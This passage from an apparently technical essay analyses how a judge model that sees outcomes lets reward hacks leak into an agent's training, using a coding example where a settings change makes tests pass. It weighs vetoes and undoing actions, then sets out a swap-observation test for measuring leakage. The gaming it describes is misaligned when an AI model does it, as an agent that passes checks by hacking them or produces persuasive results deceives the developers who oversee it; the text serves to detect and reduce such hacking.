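With a veto, a good result can no longer raise an action above its foresight rating. In the coding example, the settings change stays at 0.3 although it always passes. The repair, which passes 60% of the time, falls from 0.7 to 0.42. The agent still prefers the repair, but the margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.12. If the repair passed less than about 43% of the time, the agent would prefer the settings change. A veto therefore reduces leakage without removing it, because the agent still gains by avoiding results that look bad.

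It is safer to undo the action and leave its reward alone. If an edit breaks the tests, the software restores the old file, but the agent keeps the reward of 0.7 that the judge gave the edit beforehand. The bad result changes what happens next but not the reward for the edit, so the causal diagram gains no new path from the result to the approval. This assumes that training remains myopic. With a longer horizon, the agent would also be trained on later rewards, which can depend on whether its work survived.

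A developer can undo an action only in an environment they can restore. Files are easy to restore, but nobody can unsend an email, and a recipient may not return a payment. The developer needs to decide on such actions before they run, which brings back the delay of waiting for the judge. Frequent undoing also hides the judge's poor forecasts. If the judge keeps approving edits that later have to be reversed, its forecasts need correcting, and leaving the reward unchanged will not correct them.

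### Measuring leakage by swapping the observation

None of these remedies tells a developer how much a particular judge depends on results. A simple test is to keep the history and the action fixed and show the judge either a good or a bad observation. The developer could carry it out as follows:

1. Collect several hundred actions with their histories, including some known hacks.
2. For each action, write a plausible good observation and a plausible bad one, of similar length and format.
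3. Have a fresh copy of the judge rate the action with each version, and another rate it with no observation.
4. Average the difference between the ratings after the good and the bad observations.

Let $J^+$ be the rating after the good observation, $J^-$ the rating after the bad one, and $G=J^+-J^-$ the gap. The developer should report the spread of the gaps as well as their average, because the average could be small if the judge gives higher ratings after some good results but lower ratings after others that it treats as suspicious.

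The gap alone doesn't determine how much an action gains in training. If $p$ is the real chance of a good result and $\hat p$ the chance that the judge expects, the derivation of leakage reduces to

$$\bar J-J=(p-\hat p)\,G.$$

In the coding example, only the settings change gains from leakage, but the gap is 0.7 for both actions, so a developer couldn't use the gap alone to tell them apart.

The developer should therefore also check whether good results raise the ratings of actions that the judge rated low beforehand. The rise from the foresight rating to the rating after a good observation, $J^+-J$, is 0.2 for the repair and 0.6 for the settings change. A large rise for low-rated actions means that a good result can override the judge's initial rating, which is how an unrecognized hack would gain approval.

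Two statistical effects can exaggerate this pattern. First, ratings can't go above 1, so an action that starts at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, while one that starts at 0.2 can rise by 0.8. Comparing ratings on a log-odds scale reduces this problem. On that scale, the rating for the repair rises by 1.35 and the rating for the settings change rises by 3.04, so the limit at 1 doesn't explain the whole difference. Second, an action that got an unusually low rating by chance will probably get a higher one the next time, whatever the judge sees. To avoid this, the developer can collect two separate foresight ratings, use one to sort the actions, and measure the rise from the other.

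A judge can pass this test on recorded actions and still cause problems in training. Suppose the gap is 0.05 for 990 out of 1,000 actions and 0.8 for the other ten. The average is only about 0.06, but the agent needs to find just one kind of action with the large gap during training. The agent may also learn to produce more persuasive results than the ones the developer wrote for the test.

Tests on recorded attempts can still help in choosing a judge. Liu and colleagues found that the question and visible window that did best on recordings also did best in training, but they didn't measure reward hacking.

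If a developer lets the judge see results during training, a copy of the judge that can't see them can rate a random sample of the same actions. The average difference between the ratings with and without results estimates the leakage on the agent's current behavior. The actions whose ratings are raised most by seeing the results are the ones to inspect by hand.
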